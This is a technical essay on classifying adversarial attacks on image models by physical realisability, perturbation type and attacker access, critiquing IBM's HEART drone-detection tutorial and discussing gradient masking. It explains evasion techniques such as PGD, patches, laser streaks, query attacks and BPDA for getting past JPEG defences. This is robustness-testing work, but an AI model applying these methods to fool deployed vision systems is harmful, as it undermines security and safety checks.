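# Classifying adversarial attacks and defences by physical realisability, perturbation type and attacker access

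## The three axes and what each says about the attacker

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2017), trace the field to around 2004, when two research groups showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a learned filter while keeping the message readable. Wide interest came a decade later, after Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks mislabel photographs after changes too faint for a person to notice. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Akhtar, Mian and colleagues counted more than 3,000 new papers since their previous survey, which covered work up to the start of 2018.

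Nobody can test a model against every adversarial attack, so testers need a way to sort them. One way is to ask whether the attacker can make the change in the physical world, what kind of change it is, and how much of the model the attacker can see. HEART, a Python library for testing models in US Department of Defense use cases, calls these its "evaluation tool dimensions" and names them physical realizability, perturbation type and black/white box. Its developers picked its contents from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a larger open-source collection that IBM started.

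### The attacker's problem

Take an image classifier f. Its input x is a list of pixel values and its output f(x) is a label. The attacker wants a change d, the perturbation, such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

for an image x that the classifier had labelled correctly. If the label was wrong to begin with, the attacker has nothing to do, and for this reason HEART's *Glossary* has separate entries for two scores. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and 45 of them after an attack. Its robust accuracy, over all the images, is 45%. Its "adversarial accuracy", over the 90 it had right before, is 50%.

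As it stands the problem is too easy. The attacker could swap a photograph of a truck for a photograph of a car, and the new label would simply be right. So d has to come from some allowed set A, and the attacker's problem becomes

maximise L(x + d, y) over all d in A,

where y is the correct label and L, the loss, is a number that grows as the model's scores move away from y. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, take every attack apart in this manner, into a constrained optimisation problem and a method that searches for a solution. Three matters are still open in the formula: at what point between the world and the model the attacker can introduce d, what A contains, and what information guides the search. Each axis settles one of them.

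(Early work on deep networks posed the problem the other way round and looked for the smallest d that changes the label. That is a good way to study how sensitive a model is. For security, Biggio and Roli call it a misconception, because an attacker who has room to make a larger change will use it. They would have the tester fix the room and then push as far towards the wrong answer as it permits.)

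The examples that follow use a toy model that classifies four-pixel pictures, with each pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It computes the score 5x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 3x₄ and outputs "truck" if the score is above zero and "car" otherwise. The picture (0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6) shows a truck and scores 1.1, so the model classifies it correctly.

### Physical realisability: where the attacker acts

A lens and a sensor turn light from an object into numbers, which software resizes and passes to the model. A digital attacker changes the numbers after the sensor has produced them, or submits an edited file, and so chooses each value of d directly. A physical attacker cannot change the numbers directly and alters the scene instead. Under HEART's definition, an attack is physically realisable if someone can reproduce its perturbation in the world, for example by printing it on paper, projecting it with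 a light source or playing it through a speaker.

The camera turns a scene z into an image c(z). An attacker who alters the scene to z′ gets the perturbation d = c(z′) − c(z), which differs from one shot to the next. If a strip of dark tape lowers the first pixel of the toy picture by 0.3, the score falls to −0.4 and the classifier labels the truck a car. On a dull day the same tape lowers the pixel by only 0.2, the score stops at 0.1, and the attack fails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists changes of distance, angle and lighting, and the limits of the camera, as conditions a physical perturbation has to withstand. Attackers commonly optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once to make it withstand them, a technique called expectation over transformation.

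A tester can use the physical realisability axis to identify what access an attacker needs. A physical attacker must get near the object or the camera but needs no computer access, while a digital attacker needs access to the data path or an upload form.

Physically realisable attacks are often confused with attacks that have been physically carried out, and with real-world attacks. An attack is physically realisable if somebody could make it, whether or not anybody has. Patches are the usual example. Testers can apply them "both digitally and physically", according to HEART's *Patch Attack*, and a tester who pastes one into an image file has run a digital test of a physically realisable attack. This does not test the effect of capturing the patch with a camera. Akhtar and colleagues reserve "real-world attack" for an attack on a working system under practical conditions, rather than on a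 bare model in a laboratory, and such an attack may be digital.

### Perturbation type: which changes count

"Perturbation type" is the loosest of the three terms. HEART's entry describes a small, intentional change to the input data, the model's parameters or the training process, which defines a perturbation but doesn't distinguish between types. Two neighbouring entries help to separate them, one by defining the size of a perturbation through a norm and the other by defining a local perturbation as one that affects only some of the input values. Together they give the two main types, norm-bounded changes and patches, though some perturbations fit neither description.

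A norm condenses the whole list d into one number. Three are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling d leaves the count where it was.)
- L2 is the ordinary length of d: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

A norm-bounded attack keeps one of these numbers under a limit, the budget. Here is what four different changes do to the toy picture, whose score starts at 1.1:

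| Change d to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | New score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.10, +0.10, +0.10, +0.10) | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | truck |
| (−0.16, +0.03, +0.03, +0.10) | 4 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.06 | car |
| (−0.30, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | car |
| picture slides one pixel to the right | 3 | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.10 | car |

The change in the top row is the worst possible within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, because it moves every pixel by the full 0.1 in the harmful direction. The model still classifies the picture correctly, so no other change within that budget can succeed. The change in the second row is slightly shorter in L2 but causes a misclassification, because it is concentrated on the pixels with the largest weights. On this picture, the model is therefore safe under an L-infinity budget of 0.1 but unsafe under an L2 budget of 0.2. The claim that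 a model "is robust to small changes" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the norm and the size of the budget.

The choice of norm also affects how the altered image looks. Biggio and Roli describe L2 and L-infinity budgets as producing a faint blur over all the pixels of real photographs. L1, which adds up the absolute changes, tends to produce scattered, strongly altered pixels, like salt and pepper.

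A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only within a chosen region. Biggio and Roli's version of the attacker's problem can describe this because it gives every pixel a lower and an upper bound. Removing the limit on the norm and setting both bounds to the original value for every pixel outside the region gives a patch, inside which pixels can take any value. The third row of the table shows a one-pixel patch on the first pixel. The patch's position matters a great deal. A patch on the second pixel can at most turn it fully white, which lowers the score to 0.6, so the image is still classified as a truck.

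A norm is the wrong measure for some changes. The bottom row of the table shifts the picture sideways by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front. This is the largest change in the table by L2, but few people would notice it in a real photograph. Assion and colleagues put rotations and shifts in a separate class, and for one such attack they replace the norm with a measure of how unevenly neighbouring pixels move. HEART includes a laser beam attack, which imitates the streak that a laser pointer leaves on a camera sensor. Like a patch, the streak is local and unlimited in strength, but the attacker cannot freely choose the pixel values inside it.

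The most general case does without the original image. Akhtar and colleagues require the adversarial image to belong to the set of images to which people would still give the original label. This set includes images with faint noise, images with patches and wholly synthetic images, but nobody can compute it. Norms stay popular largely because a program can check them. Assion and colleagues object to relying on norms, arguing that no attacker will keep to them.

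### Access: what guides the search

Once the place and the allowed set are fixed, the attacker still has to search a vast number of candidates for a good d. The speed of this search depends on what the attacker knows.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. HEART's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks* treats this as the worst case for the defender but adds that such attacks can still fail. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two.

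Sources differ on where white-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and they also put attackers who know which defence is running in this class. Someone who knows the model and its parameters but has never seen the training data is grey-box under their scheme and white-box under HEART's. This situation is not rare, since it includes anyone who downloads an open model without its data. HEART's distinction seems more useful for choosing tests, because gradient attacks need the parameters but not the training data. Akhtar and colleagues would drop the term "grey-box" and speak of white-box attacks with restricted knowledge.

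A black-box attacker still knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker knows what the system is for, and so has a fair idea of its training data. For example, someone attacking a network that sorts animals knows that its developers trained it on pictures of those animals and that its inputs are pixels.

Three methods recur in nearly every robustness test.

*Projected gradient descent (PGD)* is the standard white-box attack. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget, and repeats. Under an L-infinity budget, each round updates the perturbation d by d ← P(d + a · sign(g)), where g is the gradient, a is the step size and P is the move back into the budget.

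In a *transfer attack*, the attacker starts with a surrogate, a model they own that performs the same task as the target. They can run PGD freely on the surrogate, then submit the resulting adversarial example to the target. The attack works if both models share the weakness that the example exploits.

In a *query attack*, the attacker sends inputs to the target model itself and uses the outputs, either scores or labels alone, to estimate which change to the input would do the most harm. The attacker makes that change, queries the model again, and repeats the process until the predicted label changes or the queries run out.

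On the toy model, PGD reaches the result in the top row of the table and goes no further, without causing a wrong label. A query attacker who sees scores can learn everything the white-box attacker knows. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 lifts the score from 1.10 to 1.15, so its weight must be 5. One query for the original picture and one for each of the four pixels reveal the whole model. The same method would take 150,529 queries on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. This is why HEART names the number of queries as the critical measure of a black-box attack. Better search methods need far fewer, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. A transfer attack is harder to detect because the attacker does all the work elsewhere and can attack at the first contact with the target, as HEART notes.

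### The grid

Two places to act, three kinds of change and two levels of access (with grey-box as a border zone) make twelve cells.

| Where and what | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, norm-bounded | A developer adds faint computed noise to test photos for her own model | A seller re-uploads a listing photo with slightly different noise until the marketplace's filter accepts it |
| Digital, patch | A hobbyist pastes a computed sticker into a photo to fool an open-source photo tagger | A spammer tries out small coloured squares in the corner of an advert against a mail filter |
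| Digital, no norm | A tester uses gradients to find the rotation that most confuses a model | A fraudster crops or blurs the images on a fake login page |
| Physical, norm-bounded | Someone prints a photo with faint computed noise and holds it up to a camera running a downloaded model | The same person tries the print on a shop's camera, whose model is unknown |
| Physical, patch | A person wears printed spectacle frames computed for a known face recogniser | A sender puts a sticker computed on a home-made model on a parcel, in view of a depot's camera |
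| Physical, no norm | An engineer computes the angle at which a known model fails to recognise a mug | A man puts on a wig for an online identity check |

Most of these examples are illustrations, but Vassilev and colleagues document three of them. Researchers printed the spectacle frames. The fake login pages come from a study of a commercial phishing detector, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The people who made those pages used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. The wigs come from the case of a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, got fake driving licences past the identity service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Both examples from actual crime are in the black-box column, in rows without a norm, far from PGD in the upper left corner.

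The row for physical, norm-bounded changes has the fewest entries. Printers and cameras add errors that can easily be as large as the attacker's intended noise, so a change that stays within the norm bound in the digital file may exceed it in a photograph of the print. The axes are therefore not fully independent, because choosing a physical attack rules out some kinds of change.

Akhtar and colleagues define a threat model from the defender's side, as the set of adversarial conditions against which people design and test a defence. That set is a region of this grid. The developer of the toy model can prove with simple arithmetic that it keeps its answer on this picture under any digital change of up to 0.1 per pixel, whatever the attacker knows, but this guarantee doesn't help a customer who worries about tape on the first pixel.

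Robustness is harder to prove for real networks. Some defences have a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, and its guarantee covers L2 changes. For other defences, the evidence is that certain attacks failed, which is weak evidence that any other attack, even a similar one, would fail. Biggio and Roli give the example of Šrndić and Laskov, who built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and attacked it as aggressively as they could think to, succeeding on only 0.025% of the malicious samples. They supposed that the model's non-linear form protected it, but their attack was suited to linear models, and researchers later evaded detectors of this kind by following the gradient of the non-linear model itself.

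Perturbation size matters within a cell as well as between cells. Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against a growing budget, because which of two models is more accurate can depend on the budget. They show such curves for the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had to tell 28 household objects apart. One defence rejected any image whose internal representation lay far from those of the training images. It helped at small L2 budgets, though it caused a few extra errors on clean images. At larger budgets, the network's internal representations of the altered images became indistinguishable from those of genuine images of the wrong class, even though the pictures still looked nothing like that class to a person. The defence then stopped working, a failure that a test at a single small budget would have missed.

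A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a model that withstands every white-box attack in a given row also withstands every black-box attack in that row. As the toy table shows, withstanding the attacks in one row does not guarantee withstanding those in another.

### Where the classification comes from, and what it leaves out

The three axes are a subset of an older, fuller scheme. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), which Biggio, Fumera and Roli first published in a journal in 2014, models an adversary who rationally pursues a goal, with some knowledge of the classifier and some capability to manipulate data. Biggio and Roli refined this model in *Wild Patterns*, which divides knowledge into four items (the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters) and capability into two (whether the attacker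 can alter the training data or only the inputs to the trained classifier, and which manipulations the application permits).

Assion and colleagues, who worked at Volkswagen and the testing firm neurocat, adapted the scheme to self-driving cars. Their version makes the physical question explicit, as a choice between digital and physical "data feed". They also distinguish five levels of knowledge about the model, four of which are kinds of black-box. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks on predictive models by stage of learning, goal, capability and knowledge, and divides knowledge into white-, grey- and black-box. The draft successor that NIST (2026) released for comment in November keeps that hierarchy and concentrates on attacks against AI agents.

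HEART's axes only partly match these headings. Access covers two of them, since NIST puts what the attacker knows under knowledge and the ability to send queries under capability. Biggio and Roli treat perturbation type as a capability, asking how much the attacker can alter, but Assion and colleagues place the norm with the goals, because a small norm represents the attacker's wish to go unnoticed. NIST's taxonomy has no physical axis and covers physically realisable attacks in a few lines of its section on white-box evasion.

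Two dimensions of the older scheme, one of which is the attacker's goal, have no counterpart among the three axes. Two patches for an object detector, a model that finds and labels the things in an image, can fall in the same cell even though one hides a vehicle and the other makes the detector report vehicles that are not there. A third might produce so many false detections that the system slows to a halt. A tester therefore has to choose the goal separately, and HEART's *Overview* of patch attacks advises settling it, along with the attacker's knowledge, before making a patch.

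The axes also leave out the stage of the model's life at which an attack happens. An attacker who corrupts the training data (poisoning) can plant a weakness long before anyone uses the model, and the grid has no cell for that, or for attacks that steal a model or extract private data from it. HEART's *Attack Types* lists all of these as threats, but the library so far tests only for evasion, which means changing the inputs of a trained model. The three axes classify attacks of this kind.

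## A drone object detector tested with the HEART library

HEART (Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) is the library that supplies the three axes. IBM Research develops it for test and evaluation engineers, who check models before the US military uses them. It is part of JATIC (Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability), a Pentagon programme that produces software for testing AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funds HEART's development. The parent toolbox is meant to cover all common kinds of data, task and attack. HEART contains what IBM calls an "essential subset" of it, along with metrics for the damage an attack does and wrappers that give attacks access to a model's outputs and gradients.

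### Where HEART's attacks fall on the grid

HEART's documentation describes these five attacks, among others:

| Attack | Where the attacker acts | Kind of change | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | digital | norm-bounded, whole image | white-box |
| HopSkipJump | digital | whole image, as small as possible in a norm | black-box |
| Laser beam | physical, simulated in software | streak of light, no norm | black-box |
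| Patch | digital or physical | patch | white-box or black-box |
| GRAPHITE | physical | patch suited to stickers | white-box or black-box |

PGD fits in a single cell because its name refers to a search procedure that needs white-box access. HEART's *Projected Gradient Descent* adds that the model must be differentiable end to end. HopSkipJump also fits in one cell because it uses only output labels.

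The term "patch attack" describes a strong change in a small area, but not how the attacker computes or delivers it. HEART's reference card for the attack therefore lists it as "digital or physical", with both white-box access, which HEART supports, and black-box access, which so far only the parent toolbox supports. The attack occupies four of the twelve cells, so a report that a model "passed a patch test" identifies only the perturbation type, one of the three axes. GRAPHITE, which is in the parent toolbox, restricts the size and shape of the patch so that somebody could apply it as stickers, and optimises the pattern to survive changes of viewpoint and lighting. It is therefore a physical attack, but it fills two cells because it works either with full access to the model or with its output labels alone.

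### How a laser beam ties the axes together

Someone who points a laser at a camera can choose little more than the beam's colour, angle, position and width, so HEART's code describes a beam with four numbers, each with a lower and an upper limit. The wavelength, for example, can be from 380 to 780 nanometres, roughly the range of visible light. The allowed set A in the attacker's problem contains only the changes that such a beam can make to an image, so an attacker who chooses a laser has no further choice of perturbation type.

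Because a beam is defined by only four numbers, an attacker also gains little from access to the model's parameters. Estimating a gradient one value at a time takes five queries for a beam, compared with more than 150,000 for all the pixel values of a small colour photograph. HEART's attack uses a greedy search instead of gradients. It draws a random beam on the image, alters the beam, keeps the change if the model's confidence in the correct label falls, and repeats. In the developers' example, it runs five rounds from each of ten random beams.

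The search is black-box, but the attacker still has to read the model's confidence after each try. An attacker on the ground with a laser pointer cannot do that with a passing drone, so they would have to find the beam settings beforehand on a surrogate model.

HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* applies the laser to ten aerial photographs that a classifier sorts into six classes, such as fishing vessels and oil tankers. The number of correct labels fell from eight to five. In *How to Simulate White Box Attacks*, PGD with 100 steps reduced it from eight to zero with the same classifier and photographs. The average L2 size of the change was similar for the two attacks, at 28.5 for the laser and 33.1 for PGD. But the laser adds a bright streak, while PGD changes no pixel value by more than 0.1. Filtering out faint noise may therefore help against PGD but is unlikely to help against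 the laser, which is a good reason to keep perturbation type separate from perturbation size.

(The developers also ran HopSkipJump on these photographs. For most of the ten it returned the original image, because the settings allowed a single random try at finding a mislabelled image to start from. That result reflects the settings and tells a tester nothing about the model.)

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a second example of a physical means that determines the kind of change. It describes a generative network trained on photographs of clean and damaged traffic signs. The network learned to represent a style of damage (cracks, rust, peeling paint, dirt) as a list of numbers, and to redraw a clean sign with the damage a list describes. The attack alters this list step by step instead of editing pixels directly, searching for the damage that most lowers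 a classifier's confidence in the correct sign. The allowed set A is then whatever the generator can draw. Its images may be far from the clean sign in every norm and still look like a naturally weathered sign.

Irshad and colleagues report that these signs misled classifiers both as image files and in the physical world, and that training on them made a classifier better at recognising signs with real damage. They describe the perturbation as something that emerges passively over time, which is true of natural damage but not of a pattern optimised to fool a network. Natural damage that happens to fool a network is a fault worth testing for, but an attack requires somebody to put the computed pattern on the sign.

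They do not classify attacks by perturbation type. They classify them by what the attacker knows, whether the setting is digital or physical, whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and whether the attack touches the object. They treat perturbation type as a consequence of the setting. Digital attacks usually stay within a norm to avoid being noticed, while physical ones are less constrained because they must work under varying lighting, pose and distance. This seems right for lasers and worn signs, where a tester who has chosen the physical means does not need to specify the type separately. It fails for patches, because the same pattern can be printed or pasted into a file.

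### The drone tutorial

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* (DoD here means drone object detection) follows a fictional test engineer, Amelia, who works on a project to make drones recognise vehicles, weapons and people. Its introduction describes the danger of a nearly invisible sticker that makes a detector mistake a tank for a civilian car. Amelia's detector is DETR, a public network that outputs a box, a label and a confidence for each object it finds. She runs it on five photographs from VisDrone, a collection of drone images, scaled to 800 by 800 pixels. DETR is a stand-in for a military detector, as its labels cover everyday things such as "person", "truck" and "toothbrush" but not tanks.

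She scores the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A detected box counts as correct if it has the same label as a reference box and their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. For each class, the program goes through the detections from most to least confident, records their precision as it recovers more of the reference objects, and averages these values. The mAP is the mean of these averages over the classes.

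The code discards VisDrone's annotations and instead uses the detector's own predictions on the clean photographs as reference boxes, keeping those with confidence above 0.9. The detector therefore scores exactly 1 on the clean photographs, whether or not its predictions are correct. The output printed beside that score includes the class numbers for skis, a snowboard and a mobile phone, though these may be low-confidence guesses, which need not lower the score. Comparing the detector with itself is a reasonable way to measure how much an attack changes its predictions, but it cannot establish whether the original predictions were right.

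Amelia then attacks with PGD, and mAP falls from 1 to 0.08463. In one photograph, the detector reports people where there are none. HEART's developers describe another in which it misses many objects in the middle of the picture and labels signs and trucks as snowboards. The code sets the attack to raise only the classification part of the detector's loss, not the part for box position. This is enough to make the detector miss objects, because "no object" is one of the classes that DETR can assign.

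Her defence is to compress each image as a JPEG at quality 25 before passing it to the detector. JPEG divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and expresses each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. Lower quality means larger steps. If a pattern has strength 37 and the step is 10, the result of 3.7 is rounded to 4, which the decoder multiplies back to 40. If an attack has moved the strength to 39, the decoder still restores 40, so the change disappears. But if the attack has moved it to 34, the decoder restores 30, and a change of 3 becomes a change of 10. Faint noise that isn't designed around the rounding tends to vanish, but an attacker who knows the steps can try to push pattern strengths across the rounding boundaries.

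With compression, the detector no longer reports the false people and the snowboards in the two photographs that Amelia inspects, and it detects some of the people and vehicles it had missed. HEART's developers report an mAP of 0.27401 with the defence and 0.08463 without it, and conclude that compression can be effective but does not cancel the attack.

In the last step, Amelia reasons that compression should have less effect on a strong, local change. She computes a patch, a multicoloured circle at most 50 pixels across near the top left corner. The resulting picture lacks some of the boxes in the picture from the defended detector. The developers take this as a sign that the patch defeats the defence, and they call it an adaptive attack.

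### What the code measured

The tutorial includes its code, so a reader can check which model and which images produced each result. Run in the order in which it appears, the code gives this:

| Result | Attack computed on | Boxes come from | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP 1 | no attack | bare detector, clean images | its own confident boxes on those images |
| mAP 0.08463 | bare detector | bare detector, PGD images | its confident boxes on clean images |
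| mAP 0.27401 | bare detector | detector with compression, PGD images | the bare detector's confident boxes on PGD images |
| patch picture | bare detector | bare detector, clean image | by eye, the defended detector's boxes on a PGD image |

The two attacked scores in the table have different reference boxes. After computing the score of 0.08463, Amelia runs the detector on the attacked images to draw some pictures, and the program stores the new boxes under the same name, `detections`, as the old ones. When she builds the reference for the defended detector, she therefore uses the boxes from the attacked images instead of the clean ones. The score of 0.27401 then measures how closely the defended detector agrees with an undefended detector under attack. A defence that restored every clean box would score lower for each object that the attack had hidden. The developers may have run the cells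 in another order, and the published figure may be sound. But as the code stands, the rise from 0.08463 to 0.27401 is not evidence that the defence works, and the two inspected photographs are better evidence than the score.

HEART's *How to Create Defenses* measures the effect of compression more cleanly, using a classifier and true labels. Under PGD noise computed without accounting for compression, the classifier got 4 of 12 aerial photographs right without compression and 7 with JPEG compression at quality 50. On clean photographs, compression reduced the number of correct answers from 9 to 7. The drone tutorial doesn't measure this loss of accuracy, because it doesn't score the defended detector on clean images.

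The PGD attack is also much weaker than its budget suggests. Amelia allows a change of 0.03 per pixel value but runs a single step of 0.01, so two thirds of the budget goes unused, and the projection that gives PGD its name never has anything to correct. (A setting of "norm=2" in the same lines could make a reader think that 0.03 is an L2 budget. It belongs to HEART's wrapper and not to PGD. Spread evenly over the 1.92 million values of an 800 by 800 colour image, an L2 budget of 0.03 would allow a change of about 0.00002 each.)

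The weakness of the attack makes the undefended detector's result more worrying, since one step was enough to destroy nearly all agreement with the clean output. It also makes the defence look more effective than it would against a stronger attack, because smaller noise is easier to round away. HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* uses 15 steps and a budget of 0.1 on one drone photograph, which causes the detector to report teddy bears and backpacks. Compression at quality 75 brought back some real objects, along with others that were not in the picture. The developers saw much of the performance return only at quality 15, which visibly changed the colours of a roof and some trees. They warn that even stronger attacks may defeat the defence.

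At the end of the tutorial, HEART's developers describe PGD as the worst case, in which the attacker has access to the model. That description is fair for PGD run to convergence, but a single step is a quick check.

### Access to a model and access to its defence

Amelia wants to protect the system f(c(x)), where f is the bare detector and c is compression, but she computes her attack on f(x). In effect, she tests the defence against a transfer attack, with the bare detector as the surrogate and the defended one as the target, even though PGD is in the white-box column. This corresponds to a quite plausible attacker who has downloaded the detector but doesn't know that the operator compresses the images first. An attacker who does know has better options, which the tutorial does not test.

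The developers are open about this. Ideally, they write, Amelia would attack the full model, but she cannot because gradients do not pass back through the compression. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss for the defended system is

J(x)ᵀ · g(c(x)),

where g(c(x)) is the detector's gradient at the compressed image, and J(x) is a table of how much each output value of the compression responds to each input value. Rounding produces a staircase. On the flat part of each stair a slight change of input changes nothing, so J is zero almost everywhere and the attack receives no direction to move in. (This is a simple case of gradient masking.)

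An attacker can get round the problem with a differentiable stand-in. Compression returns an image close to the one it received, so for the purpose of the gradient the attacker pretends that c changes nothing and replaces J with the identity matrix, which drops out of the product. The PGD update becomes

d ← P(d + a · sign(g(c(x + d)))).

In each round of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker compresses the current image, finds the direction that increases the detector's loss at the compressed image, and applies that step to the uncompressed one. Noise that JPEG's rounding erases has no effect on the compressed image, so the attack keeps adding changes until they are large enough to survive compression. A closer approximation of JPEG, which replaces the rounding steps with a smooth curve, may give better directions but takes more computation.

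In HEART's parent library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the simple version, an identity stand-in, is already the default for every defence that processes the input first. These defences, including the JPEG defence, are in the module *art.defences.preprocessor*. The obstacle in the tutorial therefore seems to come from how HEART connects its detectors to the toolbox, and a developer could probably remove it.

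The attack would not necessarily succeed, because compression also destroys information that the attacker wants to deliver. But an example in HEART's guide to defences shows how much recomputing an attack can matter. A classifier that the developers had trained on adversarial examples got 7 of 12 photographs right when they reused PGD images made before the training, but only 4 when they ran PGD again on the trained model. It had also got 4 right with no defence, so the whole apparent gain came from reusing images computed against the earlier model. These numbers are rough because there were only 12 photographs, and the defence was adversarial training rather than compression.

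### What happened to the patch

Amelia also computes the patch on the bare detector, for one photograph. To draw the result, the code puts boxes on the patched image, but these are the boxes that the bare detector found earlier in the clean photograph. The code never runs either the bare or the defended detector on the patched image. The missing boxes that Amelia notices come from comparing the bare detector's output on a clean photograph with the defended detector's output on a PGD image. The tutorial therefore has no result on whether a patch survives compression.

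The remedy is to run the defended detector on the patched image and draw the resulting boxes. HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks* does this with the undefended detector and the same patch settings, and shows some differences in the boxes. The developers warn that a patch can remove an object from the results simply by covering it. Testing a plain grey circle of the same size in the same place would separate this effect from that of the adversarial pattern, and HEART's general advice on patches includes a comparison of that kind.

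The attack also has an unintended goal. The code builds a targeted attack, which needs the number of the label that the detector should give to every object. Amelia passes the number of photographs instead, which is 5, the label for "airplane", so the patch is optimised to make the detector label cars and people as aeroplanes. Any missing boxes would be a side effect, and a tester who wanted to hide vehicles would need a different goal. The optimisation is also short, at 50 iterations, compared with the default of 500 for the patch attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*.

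Whether this patch counts as adaptive depends on how strictly the term is defined. Amelia chooses the patch because she knows the defence, but the computation of the patch does not take compression into account. In an example that HEART's developers give elsewhere, the computation does use knowledge of the defence. There, the defence rejects every output with a confidence below 0.8, so the attack must look for a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.8. Amelia's argument for her patch is reasonable, because strong patterns survive rounding better than weak ones. However, fine coloured speckle survives less well, and the tutorial's patch looks pixelated and multicoloured. Optimising the patch through the compression, with the same identity stand-in, would favour coarser patterns that survive it.

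### Which tests the grid prompts, and which faults it misses

The tutorial makes its best use of the classification when it moves from PGD to a patch. Amelia takes a defence that suits faint noise over the whole image and asks whether it still works against an attack from another row of the grid. This is the right test to propose, although the code doesn't run it.

With the grid, Amelia would have seen a few more tests to run. Both of her attacks are digital, but a sticker on a tank belongs in the physical rows, and its maker has no access to the data path between the drone's camera and its detector. Her patch stays in one place in the frame and never rotates, whereas a sticker on a vehicle moves, turns and shrinks as the drone flies past, so a simulation of the sticker would at least have to vary its position, angle and size. Both attacks also use the bare detector's gradients, so the black-box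 column is empty. HEART's how-to guides for object detectors cover loading a model, patches and JPEG compression, but the examples for the laser and HopSkipJump use classifiers, so a tester would have to build some of these tests herself.

The missing attack on the defence is harder to classify. HEART's third axis is access to the model, so an attacker who has the detector's parameters is white-box whether or not she knows about the compression. Under the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker also knows the defence, so Amelia's PGD test of the defended detector would not be white-box. A tester who uses HEART's axes can fix this by recording access to the model and access to the defence separately.

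The other faults don't show up on any version of the grid, because it puts the correct and faulty versions of a test in the same cell. PGD with one step shares a cell with PGD with a hundred steps. The same is true of a score against clean boxes and a score against attacked ones, and of a patch that hides trucks and a patch that makes the detector report aeroplanes. HEART's developers list checks that would have caught several of these faults: verifying every input and output of the model and the attack, and increasing the attack's strength until it succeeds, since an attack without any limit should always succeed eventually.

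These limitations are those of a teaching example and don't make HEART a poor library. The tutorial's developers say that they use five photographs to save computing time, that the settings are a starting point, and that JPEG compression comes with no guarantee. Larger tests are practical. The developers' reference card for PGD records a 28-minute run on a graphics processor, using 10,000 images and another classifier, in which accuracy fell from 81.3% to 46.3%.

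## Image classifiers attacked with full access and with queries alone

The drone tutorial left the black-box column of the grid empty, but work on image classifiers fills it well. In most of this work, the attacks are digital and norm-bounded, and only the attacker's access varies.

### Why more access should never hurt an attacker

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, because she can ignore the gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore call the black-box threat model a "strict subset" of the white-box one in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For any model and budget, the best white-box attack must lower accuracy at least as much as the best black-box attack.

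That argument is about the best attack available to each attacker, but a test runs one particular attack. PGD follows the gradient even when doing so doesn't lead to an adversarial example, so it can do worse than an attack that uses no gradients. In that case, PGD's poor result reflects the limits of the attack and is very weak evidence that the model is robust.

The toy model shows how easily this comes about. Its score for the truck picture is s = 1.1. To train or attack such a model, a program usually turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and takes −log p as the loss. The gradient of that loss is

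−(1 − p) · (5, −1, −1, −3).

At s = 1.1, p is 0.75 and the factor in front, 1 − p, is 0.25, so PGD has a direction to follow. Suppose the developer multiplies every score by 100. Every score keeps its sign, so no label changes. But s is now 110, and 1 − p is smaller than 10⁻⁴⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then all zeros and PGD never moves, however large its budget, even though dark tape on the first pixel still changes the label from truck to car.

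Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this fault in a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier got 81.30% of clean images right. An improved version of PGD, using the usual loss, lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while a random search without gradients lowered it to 47.99%. Dividing the classifier's output scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

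### Gradient masking and the defences that relied on it

A model whose gradients mislead the attack, although adversarial examples exist, shows gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable, and they distinguish three causes:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, typically because the defence rounds its input, as JPEG compression does.
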